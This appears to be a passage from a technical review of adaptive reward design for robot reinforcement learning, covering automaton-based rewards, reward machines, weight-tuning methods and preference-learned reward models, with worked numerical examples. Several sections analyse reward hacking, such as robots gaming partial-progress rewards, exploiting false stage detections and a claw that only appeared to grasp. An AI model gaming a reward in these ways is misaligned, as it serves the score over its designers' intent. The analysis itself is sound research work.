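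Changing η can't solve the problem. With η = 0, the hybrid reward is the same as the progression reward, and collecting one flag gives the highest return. Raising η lowers the return from finishing slightly more than the return from collecting one flag, so finishing never gives the highest return of the three.

A designer who understood the faults could still repair this example by hand. Under the progression reward, the fault is the heavy discounting, and finishing is the best policy for any γ above about 0.915. Under the hybrid reward, the main fault is that the episode ends at the yellow flag, so the robot never incurs the penalty of 1.5 per step implied by the trap's distance of 15. If the episode always ran for 25 steps, touching yellow would be worth about −8.5. With full-length episodes and γ = 0.99, the original hybrid reward makes finishing the best of the three policies, at −1.53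 against −2.17 for one flag. The example therefore doesn't show that this task needs an adaptive reward, though an update rule has the advantage that nobody has to work out what went wrong.

### Raising the reward for the next stage

After every N episodes, the program calculates how often the robot completed the task. If the success rate is below a threshold λ, it looks up the most advanced stage that the learned policy reaches. It then adds a constant θ only to the distances of that stage and all others at least as far from the end.

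Suppose the robot has learned to collect one flag, and θ is 100. The distance of each one-flag stage rises from 1 to 101, the starting stage from 2 to 102 and the trap from 15 to 115. The accepting stage stays at 0. The first flag still earns 102 − 101 = 1, but the second now earns 101. Finishing is therefore worth

0.9¹⁵ × 1 + 0.9¹⁹ × 101 ≈ 13.85,

while the return for one flag remains 0.39. The program also compares each new reward for progress with its original value and uses the larger of the two, so an update can't push one below where it started.

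Adding θ would also increase the hybrid reward's penalties, which depend on the distances. The program therefore divides η by θ at each update. In the grid, η falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the penalty for a step at the start is 0.102 instead of 0.2. Finishing is then worth 12.97, far more than either alternative. Raising rewards after failure might give a robot a reason to fail on purpose, but only if its learning accounts for future updates.

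In the calculation for the hybrid reward, Kwon and colleagues make the favourable assumption that the robot has been collecting one flag when the update comes. But the original hybrid reward favours the yellow flag, and a robot that had learned to run into it would never have left the starting stage except to fail. The update would then add 100 to the distances of only the starting stage and the trap, raising the reward for the first flag to about 101. Collecting one flag would be worth 38.5 and finishing only 20.1.

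A second update would raise the reward for the other flag to about 101 as well. The robot would still earn more from one flag than from finishing, 39.1 compared with 34.4, because it gets that flag sooner. Finishing would earn more only after a third update raised the last flag's reward to about 201, making the totals 47.9 for finishing and 39.1 for one flag. A larger θ would not have reduced the number of updates, since it raises the rewards for both flags. The method does eventually make finishing the best option, but it first rewards a different kind of gaming more highly for two rounds of training.

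### What the theorem proves

Kwon and colleagues prove that after a finite number of updates, there is a policy that is optimal under the current reward and also makes the best possible progress through the task. Their argument works the same way as the grid calculation. If a robot goes no further than the most advanced stage reached so far, its rewards for progress don't change, because all the distances involved rise by the same amount. A robot that gets past that stage earns an extra θ, discounted according to how long it takes to do so.

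Suppose a policy that gets past the stage has so far been worth σ less than the current best policy. Suppose also that it succeeds with probability p, and only on the last of H steps. The update makes it the better policy if

θ > σ / (p γᴴ⁻¹).

An automaton has only a finite number of stages, so the robot can improve in this way only a finite number of times.

The condition can require a very large θ. With γ = 0.99, episodes of 1,000 steps, a 1% chance of success and σ = 0.05, θ would have to be more than 100,000. This assumes the worst case, where the robot only ever succeeds on the last step, and most robots would sometimes succeed earlier. But σ can also grow with θ after an earlier update, as it did when the first flag's reward rose to 101. One update may then not be enough, however large θ is, and the program has to keep repeating it.

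The theorem does not give the number of updates. It also concerns the optimal policy for each reward, and the learner may not find that policy. In the grid, the robot has to discover the longer route before a reward of 101 at its end can have any effect.

"Best possible progress" is also a weak standard, because a policy counts as reaching a stage if it has any chance of getting there. A policy that completes the task once in a thousand attempts counts as having made full progress. The update rule has the same weakness. If the learned policy sometimes completes the task but its success rate is below the threshold, the formula adds θ to every distance, including that of the accepting stage, so the differences between stages stay the same and the progression reward doesn't change. The method therefore encourages a robot to reach a stage for the first time but does much less to make it reach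 that stage reliably.

The theorem also proves something different from the invariance results for potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma classes the method as replacing the reward, not adding to it, and notes that the proof concerns progress through the automaton. The proof does not show that the best policies for some original task reward stay the same. Bahrpeyma's review includes no additive shaping method that both revises its bonus according to measured performance and is proven to preserve the best policies exactly. Nothing rules such a method out, but revising a bonus according to performance does not by itself keep it in the form that the invariance proofs require.

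### Reward machines

Most of the methods that Kwon and colleagues compare with their own use *reward machines*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced these in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* as finite-state machines that change state as events occur and specify the reward along the way. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes versions with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failures that the robot can't recover from. For a coffee delivery task, a reward machine might give a reward of 0 when the robot picks up a cup and 1 when it then enters the office.

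A reward machine closely resembles a task automaton with rewards attached, and programs can build one from a temporal-logic formula. Its reward is not adaptive in the sense used here, because the rule for computing it stays fixed.

A reward machine helps mainly by giving the learner the structure of the reward, whereas most learners receive only a number. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) splits the machine into parts and learns a policy for each part at the same time. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that QRM finds an optimal policy if the learner keeps its values in a table.

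*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes further ways to use this structure. With counterfactual experiences, or CRM, the learner reuses each step as if the robot had been at a different stage. If the robot walks into the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the program can work out that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee, and it trains the learner on that case too. A hierarchical method, HRM, learns a separate skill for each move between the machine's states, plus a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. HRM can learn quickly, but the quickest way to finish one stage may leave the robot badly placed for the next.

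### What the experiments found

Kwon and colleagues used four simulated environments:

- In the office world, the robot moves on a 12-by-9 grid, fetches coffee and mail in either order, delivers them and avoids obstacles.
- In the taxi world, it picks up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and drives to one of four destinations.
- In the water world, it moves in a box with six floating balls and must touch them by colour in a set order.
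- In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot in a flat, side-on world controls six joints and tries to reach the farthest of five locations.

Each environment had three versions. In the deterministic version, actions always worked as expected, while in the noisy version they sometimes went wrong. In the infeasible version, the robot could not complete the task, for instance because something blocked the office or the blue balls were missing.

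Kwon and colleagues compared their adaptive rewards with QRM, CRM and HRM, each with potential-based shaping, and with a "naive" reward fixed at 1 for every move closer to acceptance. They ran each method 10 times. At regular intervals they paused training and tested the current policy for five episodes, using a separate, fixed score of 1 for each completed sub-goal.

The adaptive rewards usually produced better policies with less training. They reached a 100% success rate and the maximum score in most of the deterministic environments, and the adaptive hybrid reward did best overall. Both did worse in the noisy and infeasible versions than in the deterministic ones.

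The adaptive method's advantage over reward machines was clearest when the task was infeasible. Kwon and colleagues explain that the potentials used with the reward machines gave the same value to good and bad final states, such as completing a sub-goal and hitting an obstacle. A more basic reason may be policy invariance. If a robot earns a reward only for completing a task that it can't complete, every policy has a return of zero. A correct potential-based bonus must preserve that tie, so it can't make two completed stages better than none. The adaptive method breaks the tie because it gives up invariance and rewards partial progress directly.

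Whether this is an improvement depends on the task. An office robot that fetches the coffee but can't deliver it has probably done no harm, but a repair robot that removes a part and can't fit the replacement may leave the machine worse than before. A reward for partial progress would still encourage the robot to remove the part. The designer would have to write the formula so a half-finished repair does not count as progress.

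QRM and CRM did better than the adaptive rewards only in the noisy office world. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their robot got stuck on a policy of fetching coffee from the nearer machine, which left it a longer route to the mail and the office. The update rule would have struggled to correct this. If the robot succeeded often enough, there would be no update, and if it succeeded only occasionally, an update would leave the differences between the stages unchanged.

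The HalfCheetah results are the most relevant to robots because it is the only task with anything like a robot's body. In all three versions, the naive reward did about as well as the adaptive ones, whether the learner used DDPG, which trains from a replay buffer, or PPO or A2C, which use fresh data. Kwon and colleagues think this may be because the five locations are equally far apart, so a fixed reward of 1 for each suits the task well. In the other environments, the naive reward was usually the worst method.

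Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the reward machines did poorly only because they lacked rewards for intermediate stages. They added a reward of 1 for each stage in the deterministic office and taxi worlds, on top of the potential-based shaping, and all three reward-machine methods got worse. So the advantage of the adaptive rewards does not come simply from rewarding intermediate stages, although a different combination of stage rewards and shaping might have worked better.

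Results varied more between runs with DDPG than with PPO and A2C. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to random exploration and the large replay buffer, which held a million transitions, few of them with a positive reward. Outdated rewards may also have contributed. An update can raise the reward for a move from 1 to 101, and Kwon and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated the rewards already in the buffer.

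The published version of the paper dropped "complex robotic tasks" from its earlier title. The new title fits the evidence better, since two of the four environments are small grids, one is a box of balls, and the fourth is a running robot that only has to move forwards. Both versions leave real-world applications, such as autonomous driving, to future work.

### Choosing how much and how often to update

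The method needs a value for θ and for N, the number of episodes between updates. Kwon and colleagues varied both in the taxi and water worlds. In the infeasible versions, training converged with θ at 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000, so its exact size did not seem to matter much once it was large. Larger values of N slowed convergence in these versions. In the feasible versions, larger values of N helped because the robot had more time to learn from one reward before the program changed it.

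They recommend initially setting N to the total training budget divided by the number of stages. They also suggest shorter intervals and a smaller θ when the task may be infeasible. This advice is hard to follow because a designer often doesn't know in advance whether a task is feasible, and a low success rate early in training could mean that the task is impossible or that the robot hasn't learned it yet.

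They suggest starting θ at the sum of all the initial rewards for progress. In the flag grid that sum is less than 10, but the worked example sets θ to 100 and the tests set it to at least 2,000. A designer would probably have to try several values, each requiring another training run. These extra runs matter in any comparison with a fixed reward, because the designer could use the same number of runs to improve the fixed reward by hand.

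### Detecting the stages on a real robot

The theorem assumes that the formula and the detection of events are both correct. If the designer leaves an obstacle out of the formula, the automaton will not account for it, and no update will add it. If a detector is wrong, the automaton can advance to the next stage when the robot has done nothing useful. For example, a detector that checked only the height of a brick's bottom face would count a flipped brick as lifted, and the arm would receive the reward for that stage.

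Updates can make such errors more harmful. When a robot can't complete a task, its success rate stays at zero, so the program keeps adding θ every N episodes. After 20 updates with θ = 2,000, entering the stage that the robot can't reach would be worth more than 40,000. This does no harm if the robot never collects the reward. But if a detector reports the stage by mistake in one episode out of a thousand, that adds more than 40 to the average reward per episode before discounting, possibly far more than the robot earns from the stages it actually reaches. The robot would then have a strong incentive to repeat whatever caused the false report.

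A simulator can usually provide the exact position of every object. *ARM-FM* (2025), in which foundation models write the reward machines, includes tests on five simulated arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as placing a nut on a peg and pushing a box with a stick. The learner receives the position of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper, and the position and orientation of the objects. A physical robot has to estimate most of this from cameras and other sensors, so its stage detector will sometimes be wrong.

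*Do It for HER* (2026) allows logical formulas to contain arithmetic conditions on measured quantities. A standard solver checks these conditions, so the designer doesn't have to program a detector for each one. To help with the sparse rewards that logical formulas tend to produce, the paper also combines counterfactual experiences with hindsight replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) connects reward machines to a logic that can set thresholds and deadlines for continuous measurements, and *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) applies reward machines to grasping. These approaches can make the conditions for a stage more precise, but they still depend on the robot's measurements being correct.

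*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) refines the specification, which Kwon and colleagues' method leaves fixed. Refinement could in principle add a missing stage, whereas changing θ can only alter how much the existing stages are worth.

The stages can also be learned from data. *SARM2* (2026) trains a reward model for robot manipulation that estimates which stage the robot has reached, using a vocabulary of basic actions shared across tasks. Its predecessor, SARM, needed people to label the stage in every frame of the training data and had to be retrained for each new task. With a learned stage detector, the designer doesn't have to write a rule such as "3 cm above the table", but the detector's mistakes can be harder to predict, and nobody can check it by reading a formula.

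## How can the weights of several reward terms be tuned while a robot learns?

Kwon and colleagues' update rule raises the reward for the next stage of a task. Many robots instead have to meet several demands at once. A delivery robot should reach its destination without hitting anything, at a sensible speed and without jerking. Designers usually combine such demands in a weighted sum,

R_w = R + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_K F_K,

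where R is the task reward, each F is an auxiliary reward or penalty, and each w is its weight.

The right weight can depend on how much the robot has already learned. For example, a robot might earn 20 for reaching its destination and lose 2 for a collision, which ends the attempt. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts and crashes in the other 19, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9 on average, so the robot does better by standing still. Once it succeeds in four attempts out of five, an attempt is worth 15.6 on average and the penalty hardly matters. This suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it later. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues for the reverse, because a collision penalty teaches caution early on but later keeps the robot needlessly far from obstacles. Both arguments are plausible, so a designer can't easily tell in advance whether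 to raise or lower a weight during training. Methods for changing the weights differ mainly in what they measure before each change.

### Phasing terms in

The simplest rule is a timetable. For example, a penalty's weight after k rounds of training could be

w(k) = w_final (1 − e^(−k/τ)).

With τ = 1,000, the weight reaches 63% of its final value after 1,000 rounds and 95% after 3,000. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues used a similar exponential schedule for legged robots, rewarding mainly locomotion at first and gradually increasing the weights of the penalties. Such a schedule needs no measurements, but it increases the penalties at the same rate whether or not the robot has learned to walk.

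Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, replaced the timetable with a test of progress. They split the reward into a base part r_b, which covers the task and any shaping towards it, and a constraint part r_c, which covers demands such as smoothness. The robot first trains on r_b alone and then on

r = r_b + w_c r_c.

The two-stage reward was tested on 15 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection that includes balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body run. The constraint term penalised the average size of the robot's actions, so a robot that did nothing received no penalty. If a beginner gets 0.05 per step for clumsy movements of average size 0.6, its total reward with w_c = 1 is −0.55, and it does better by keeping still. A skilled robot that gets 0.9 with actions of the same size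 has a total of 0.3. The two-stage reward lets the robot reach that level of skill before the penalty applies.

The program switches to the full reward when the policy's loss has stayed below a threshold for 20,000 steps. This loss is normally the negative of the return that the critic predicts, so the threshold of −50 used for these tasks means a predicted return above 50. The test is convenient because the learner already computes the loss, but a critic that overestimates returns could trigger the switch too early. A robot that never reaches the threshold never leaves the first stage. In some tasks, one or two of the four training runs never switched, usually because the robot hadn't learned the task.

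Freitag and colleagues also kept rewards in the replay buffer from becoming outdated by storing both r_b and r with every transition. After the switch, the critic could then learn from old experience with the new reward. This was possible because they knew both versions of the reward in advance. However, in three tasks where the two-stage reward had helped, emptying the buffer at the switch hardly changed the results, while resetting the neural networks made them much worse. The benefit came mainly from starting the second stage with a policy that could already do the task.

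With w_c = 0, the two-stage method and ordinary training did about equally well, as expected. With w_c = 1, the two-stage method earned at least as much base reward in nearly every task. In several tasks, including the running task, the robot learned only to save effort under ordinary training. The two-stage method also helped a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while keeping to a reference speed and a planned path. The version built on SAC, a learning algorithm that uses a replay buffer, kept a high success rate even with the largest constraint weights. It switched stages after an average of about 477,000 of a million steps, compared with 170,000 for a less successful version built on another algorithm, TD3, so switching later may be better.

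These results come from four training runs per setting, and none used physical robots. In some tasks a good policy got worse after the switch, and Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold strongly affects the outcome. They also cite earlier work that found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective. This kind of curriculum ends with the designer's original reward, so it can help the robot learn under that reward but can't correct a badly chosen w_c.

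### Tightening a tolerance as errors fall

Bora's humanoid crept forwards because its speed-tracking reward, exp(−e²/σ²), was almost flat near zero error. The same curve is also flat at large errors. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a paper on training humanoids to copy recorded motions, reports that the slope peaks when e²/σ² is 0.5 and falls to 30% of that peak at 2.5 and 3.5% at 5. A robot therefore learns almost nothing from a tight tolerance (small σ) early in training, when its errors are large, or from a loose one later, when its errors are small.

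Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, change the tolerance during training. Their reward for each tracked quantity, such as the joint angles, is

r = exp(−x/σ),

where x is usually the mean squared error. A little calculus shows why σ should follow the error. The slope of this reward has size (1/σ)exp(−x/σ), which is largest when σ = x. For an error of 0.1, the slope is 3.7 with σ = 0.1, but only 0.9 with σ = 1 and 0.3 with σ = 0.02.

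Xie and colleagues derive a similar result from a problem with two levels. The inner level finds the best policy for a given σ, and the outer level chooses the σ whose trained policy has the smallest total error. Under simplifying assumptions, the best σ equals the average error of the best policy. Nobody knows that error before training, so they use a running average x̂ of the robot's current error instead:

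σ ← min(σ, x̂).

If σ starts at 1 and the average error falls to 0.3 and then to 0.1, σ falls with it. Because of the minimum, σ can never rise again. Xie and colleagues impose this to keep training stable, but it means the rule can't readjust when tracking gets worse. If the error returns to 0.3 while σ stays at 0.1, the slope of the reward is 0.5, compared with 1.2 if σ had risen as well, so the robot gets less guidance when its error is larger.

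Tightening can also change which behaviour is best. For example, suppose two policies copy a motion that has an easy half and a hard half. The even policy has an error of 0.1 in both halves, and the uneven policy has no error in the easy half and an error of 0.3 in the hard half.

| Tolerance σ | Average reward, even policy | Average reward, uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.870 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.525 |

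With the loose tolerance, the even policy earns more reward. But once the robot has learned it, the average error is 0.1, so the rule sets σ to 0.1, and the uneven policy then earns more reward even though its average error is 50% larger. If the designer wants a low average error, a robot that then changes to the uneven policy is reward hacking under Opryshko and colleagues' definition. This example is constructed, and in practice other reward terms and the physics of the motion may rule out such a change.

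Xie and colleagues tested the rule on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 controlled joints, and trained a separate policy for each motion. On easy motions, the average position error of the robot's body parts was 53 mm, compared with 234 mm for OmniH2O, an earlier method with fixed tolerances. On hard motions, the error was 290 mm, compared with 446 mm for OmniH2O, but results varied so much between the three training runs that the difference was not statistically significant. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the tolerances may not account for all of the difference in error.

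A closer test compared the adaptive rule with four fixed settings of σ. Each fixed setting did well on some motions and worse on others, while the adaptive rule was close to the best on all. Two of the fixed settings were roughly the smallest and largest values the adaptive rule had ended with. None gave each motion its own final value from the start, so the benefit may come from finding a suitable tolerance for each motion and not from tightening it gradually. Even then, the rule would be useful because it finds that value without a separate search.

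The policies also worked on a physical G1. In ten trials of a Tai Chi sequence, the error relative to the robot's own body was 37 mm, close to the 33 mm in simulation. Xie and colleagues did not run a fixed-tolerance policy on the physical robot for comparison.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer may not know how heavily to penalise motor effort but may know how much effort the motors can stand. Constraint methods start from that limit and find the weight during training. The policy trains on R − λC, where C is the cost and λ is its weight, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the program measures the average cost and updates the weight:

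λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − limit)).

With a measured cost of 0.3, a limit of 0.1, a step size η of 0.5 and a penalty weight λ of 1.0, the new weight is 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.1. If the cost later drops to 0.05, λ falls by 0.025 per round. The penalty weight grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

However, the weight may never settle. Suppose a walking robot has only two gaits. The fast one earns a task reward of 1.0 at a cost of 0.3, and the slow one earns 0.8 at a cost of 0.05. The slow gait is better whenever λ is above 0.8, but its cost is below the limit, so λ keeps falling until it drops below 0.8 and the robot changes to the fast gait. One round of fast walking then adds 0.1 to λ, and four rounds of slow walking take it away again. The average cost over those five rounds is exactly the limit of 0.1, but one policy in five has a cost three times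 the limit, and training may stop on that policy. A smaller step size makes λ swing less but doesn't end the alternation. A robot with a continuous range of speeds could settle in between, and a designer can check the cost of the final policy before using it.

A limit that the robot can't meet while walking causes a different failure. If its lowest possible cost while walking is 0.3, λ rises by 0.1 every round until the robot does best by not walking. A limit on average cost also allows rare but severe violations, which matters if a single overload can break a gearbox.

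Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019), is a method of this type. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested it on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid, with a limit of 0.25 on the average torque across the joints. They compared it with their own method, which can use the same torque term or ignore it. On the hopper, two versions of their method earned far more task reward than RCPO by first reducing the torque and then raising it again.

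Whether this counts as a success depends on why the designer included the torque term. If the designer hoped that gentle movements would be easier to learn, the robot was right to stop following it. But if the term protects the motors, the robot with the higher score is worse. Hu and colleagues were interested only in task reward, so their comparison disadvantages methods that keep the robot within limits. Their method suits terms that are hints whose value the designer is unsure of, while a multiplier is more suitable for requirements.

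### Learning which terms help

Hu and colleagues call their method bi-level optimisation of parameterized reward shaping, or BiPaRS. An inner loop trains the policy on the weighted reward, and an outer loop changes the weights to raise the task reward:

- Inner loop: find the policy π_w that maximises the return under R + wF.
- Outer loop: find the w that maximises J_R(π_w), the return of that policy under R alone.

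The task reward is the criterion for choosing the weight w. Finding w by trial and error would require a complete training run for every value tried. BiPaRS instead estimates, during a single run, how a small change in w would affect the task return.

One version does this by looking at the most recent policy update. Suppose a single number θ describes the policy, and the update was

θ′ = θ + α(g_R + w g_F),

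where α is the learning rate and g_R and g_F are the changes that the task reward and the auxiliary reward each favour. A slightly larger w would have moved θ′ further in the direction of g_F. If the task return also rises in that direction, the auxiliary reward is helping and w should increase. With α = 0.1, g_F = 2 and a task return that changes by −3 per unit of θ′, raising w by 1 would change the task return by about 0.1 × 2 × (−3) = −0.6. An outer step size of 0.5 then reduces w from 1.0 to 0.7. Another version of BiPaRS gives the weights to the policy as an input, and a third also counts the effects of w on earlier updates.

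The weight w can fall below zero, which turns a misleading reward into a useful penalty. Hu and colleagues tested this by penalising an agent for making a tilting pole more upright. The agent did badly throughout training when the penalty was simply added to the task reward. Two versions of BiPaRS learned negative weights. In the version of the task with continuous actions, they kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps, about as long as an agent trained on the task reward alone.

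The weight can also differ between states and actions. This helped when the auxiliary reward was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for one leaning the other way. But when the reward was equally helpful or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked better and faster than any of the more flexible versions.

In another test, Hu and colleagues saved the weights learned for the harmful reward and kept them fixed while training new policies. The new policies learned much faster and ended up better than those trained while the weights were changing. In this small task, much of the benefit therefore came from the weights that the search found. The search is still useful for finding them, but good results with changing weights don't prove that the weights needed to keep changing.

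Looking back at only one or a few updates can be short-sighted, because an auxiliary reward may help at first and mislead the robot later. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, address this with a method called BARFI, which asks how the fully trained policy would shift if the weight changed. Imagine a robot whose task reward is highest at a speed of 1 metre per second, while an auxiliary reward of the same shape is highest at 3. With equal weights it settles at 2. Raising the auxiliary weight by 10% would move it to about 2.05, further from the best speed for the task, so the weight should fall. In this example the program can calculate the shift from the curvature of the two rewards at the point where the robot has settled, without repeating the training. In general the formula is

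dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A,

where θ describes the trained policy and φ the reward. H measures how quickly the policy's learning signal changes with θ, and A measures how quickly it changes with φ.

BARFI approximates H⁻¹ because computing it exactly would take far too long for a neural network with many parameters. The formula also holds only if the inner loop has converged, which is a strong assumption for a robot still learning to walk. BARFI shortens each inner loop by starting it from the previous policy.

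BARFI can learn a new reward term as well as weights for existing ones, and it can adjust the discount factor. Gupta and colleagues add a small penalty for a high discount factor, because otherwise ignoring the auxiliary reward could score as well in the outer loop as using it. A low discount factor steers the outer loop toward rewards that promptly reflect whether an action was good.

BARFI was also tested on harmful rewards. One grid task gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 50 each time the agent entered the central square. Three visits to the centre earn more than the goal, so an agent trained on the plain sum is liable to circle there, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. In a pole-balancing task with a bonus for imitating a bad policy, BARFI scored 475.5 on average, compared with 9.04 when the bonus was added directly.

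Potential-based shaping reached a perfect 500 with the same bad advice but only 8.98 with good advice. This happened because Gupta and colleagues gave potentials to actions as well as states and left out the correction that this requires. An agent that follows good advice worth 1 at every step then receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 each time, but it earns 0.99 if it ignores the advice once and follows it at the next step. The comparison therefore shows what goes wrong without the correction, but provides little evidence about ordinary potentials, which depend only on the state.

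BARFI's hardest test was HalfCheetah, the simulated runner that Kwon and colleagues also used. In this test, the runner received a reward for moving forwards and a penalty for using its joints. When the penalty was small, it learned to run with both BARFI and ordinary training. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, it made progress only with BARFI. As with the hopper, this is an improvement only if the penalty was a hint and not a requirement.

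Both methods depend on the task reward for guidance. If the robot never succeeds, the task return is zero whatever the weights are, so the outer loop has no basis for adjusting them. BARFI therefore begins with a warm-up on the plain sum of the rewards, in which the auxiliary reward has to produce the first successes. The outer loop also can't repair a mistaken task reward, and may exploit its faults more effectively. A study from about the same time as BARFI analysed how fast such two-level methods converge, and the tolerance rule in *KungfuBot* comes from a two-level problem simple enough to solve with a formula.

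### A second network that sets the weights

Wang and colleagues avoid calculating how a weight affects the policy. In their method, Reward Training Wheels or RTW, a second reinforcement learner called the teacher learns by trial and error which weights help the robot, called the student. The teacher has its own state, action and reward:

- Its state is a recent history of the weights, the student's task reward and each of the student's auxiliary rewards.
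- Its action is a new set of weights, each between 0 and 1.
- Its reward is the task reward that the student earns with those weights.

Both networks update after each round of training. The teacher's task is difficult because a weight's effect may only appear many rounds later, and because the teacher's state contains very little information about the student. Wang and colleagues list the state as 7 numbers for a task with three auxiliary rewards and 9 for a task with four. Three weights, one task reward and three auxiliary rewards make 7, so the history seems to cover just one round. If so, the teacher could hardly distinguish an improving student from a stuck one with the same latest scores.

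Wang and colleagues tested RTW in simulation on a robot driving through narrow corridors and on a vehicle crossing steep, rough ground. The off-road vehicle received a reward of 1,000 for reaching its target, smaller rewards for progress and speed, and penalties for stalling and for tilting too far. During training, the weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32. The weight on the tilt penalty rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.42. The weights on speed and stalling rose together, from just over 0.5 to 0.65.

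Wang and colleagues liken this to removing a child's training wheels. The tilt penalty partly fits the comparison, but its weight ended only slightly below where it started, and none of the four weights came close to zero. They also conclude that the teacher recognised speed and stalling as related, because the two weights rose together. Two weights can rise together for other reasons, and a single set of curves is weak evidence for that conclusion.

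The table gives the success rates. The expert's weights stayed fixed, and the random weights changed throughout training without regard to the robot's progress.

| Weights | Corridors | Off-road, simulated | Off-road, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTW teacher | 82.67% ± 1.95 | 76.67% ± 2.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Expert | 80.32% ± 1.98 | 34.44% ± 9.56 | 2 of 5 |
| Random | 76.15% ± 2.74 | 12.22% ± 6.85 | 1 of 5 |

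In the corridors, RTW's advantage over the expert is 2.35 percentage points, only slightly more than one standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. However, RTW also reached 80% success with about 35% less training.

The off-road difference is much larger. The averages and standard deviations fit three sets of 30 trials, with 69 successes out of 90 for RTW and 31 out of 90 for the expert's weights. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. But Wang and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each method, and if all 90 trials used one trained policy, the gap could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. They also report a maximum success rate of about 20% for the expert's weights during training, which doesn't match the 34% in the final test.

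The expert's weights may also have been a weak baseline. A conventional planner, which finds a path without reinforcement learning, succeeded in 53% of the off-road trials, well ahead of the expert's weights but clearly behind RTW.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues drove a one-tenth-scale vehicle over a bed of rocks. It succeeded in all five runs with RTW and in two of five with the expert's weights. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this favourable to RTW would occur about 8% of the time (a one-sided exact test). The evidence that RTW beats random weights is stronger, with a corresponding figure of about 2%. The physical vehicle also rolled less from side to side with RTW, by 4.8 degrees on average compared with 9.1 with the expert's weights. In simulation, the figure was 5.5 degrees for both.

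The random weights did worse than the expert's in every test, so changing the weights does not help by itself. But the comparison doesn't show that the teacher's timing mattered, because random changes give the student an unsteady reward, which could make learning harder even if every setting were reasonable. A more informative comparison would train new students with the teacher's final or average weights held fixed from the start, as Hu and colleagues did with their saved weights. If those students did as well, RTW would be a good way to find fixed weights. If they did worse, that would be evidence that a robot needs different weights at different stages.

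### Rewards that respond to terrain

RTW gives every part of the terrain the same weights at any given moment. A designer might instead want a four-legged robot to lift its feet higher on rubble than on a flat floor, and could make the weight on foot height depend on the ground:

w(h) = 0.2 + 0.6h,

where h runs from 0 on flat ground to 1 on the roughest. A reward like this is *terrain-adaptive* in the ordinary sense of the word, but the same step on the same rock earns the same reward on the first day of training and on the last, so the rule is fixed. It stays fixed even if the reward uses a map of the ground that the robot can't sense, although the robot then can't always tell why it earned more in one place than in another.

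A reward is adaptive if events in training change the numbers in its formula, for instance if an update rule raises a weight from 0.6 to 0.9 because the robot keeps tripping. The BiPaRS reward is adaptive because an outer loop keeps revising its weights, which also depend on the state. When Hu and colleagues saved those weights and stopped the outer loop, the weights still differed from state to state, but the reward was no longer adaptive.

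Moving a robot to rougher ground as it improves is a different method, which makes the task harder but keeps the reward function the same. Wang and colleagues point out that most curricula in robotics work this way. The average reward of a quadruped trained like this may still change a great deal from week to week.

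## Can people, learned models or language models revise the reward during training?

Tuning weights works only when somebody has already written the reward terms, and for some tasks writing them is the hard part. Most people can tell whether a towel is neatly folded, but few could write a formula for neatness from joint angles and camera pixels. The reward can instead come from judgements of the robot's behaviour, collected repeatedly as that behaviour changes. These judgements can come from a person, a model that evaluates camera images, or a program that records which attempts succeeded. A language model can also write the reward as code and revise it based on the results of training.

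### Learning a reward from comparisons

People usually find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to score either one consistently. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used such choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts the reward. The claw that only appeared to grasp its object learned from such a model.

The usual formula for the choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

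P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Here r(A) is the model's score for clip A, normally the sum of the rewards it predicts for the clip's frames. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices people made. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picked A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they picked B, in which case training lowers A's score and raises B's.

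Only the difference between the scores matters, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies, and the program has to set it by some other rule. Adding 5 to the score of every clip changes none of the probabilities, but it can change the best behaviour when an episode can end early. A robot that loses 0.1 per step scores more by finishing quickly, while a robot that gains 4.9 per step scores more by carrying on for as long as possible.

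In each training cycle, the robot acts and the program stores clips. People compare some pairs of clips, the program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy trains on the new reward until the next batch of comparisons. People have to keep comparing clips because the improved policy does things that nobody has judged yet. If every early clip shows an arm waving, the comparisons may teach the reward model to favor fingers near the brick, but they can't teach it to prefer a lifted brick to a flipped one until the arm has done both.

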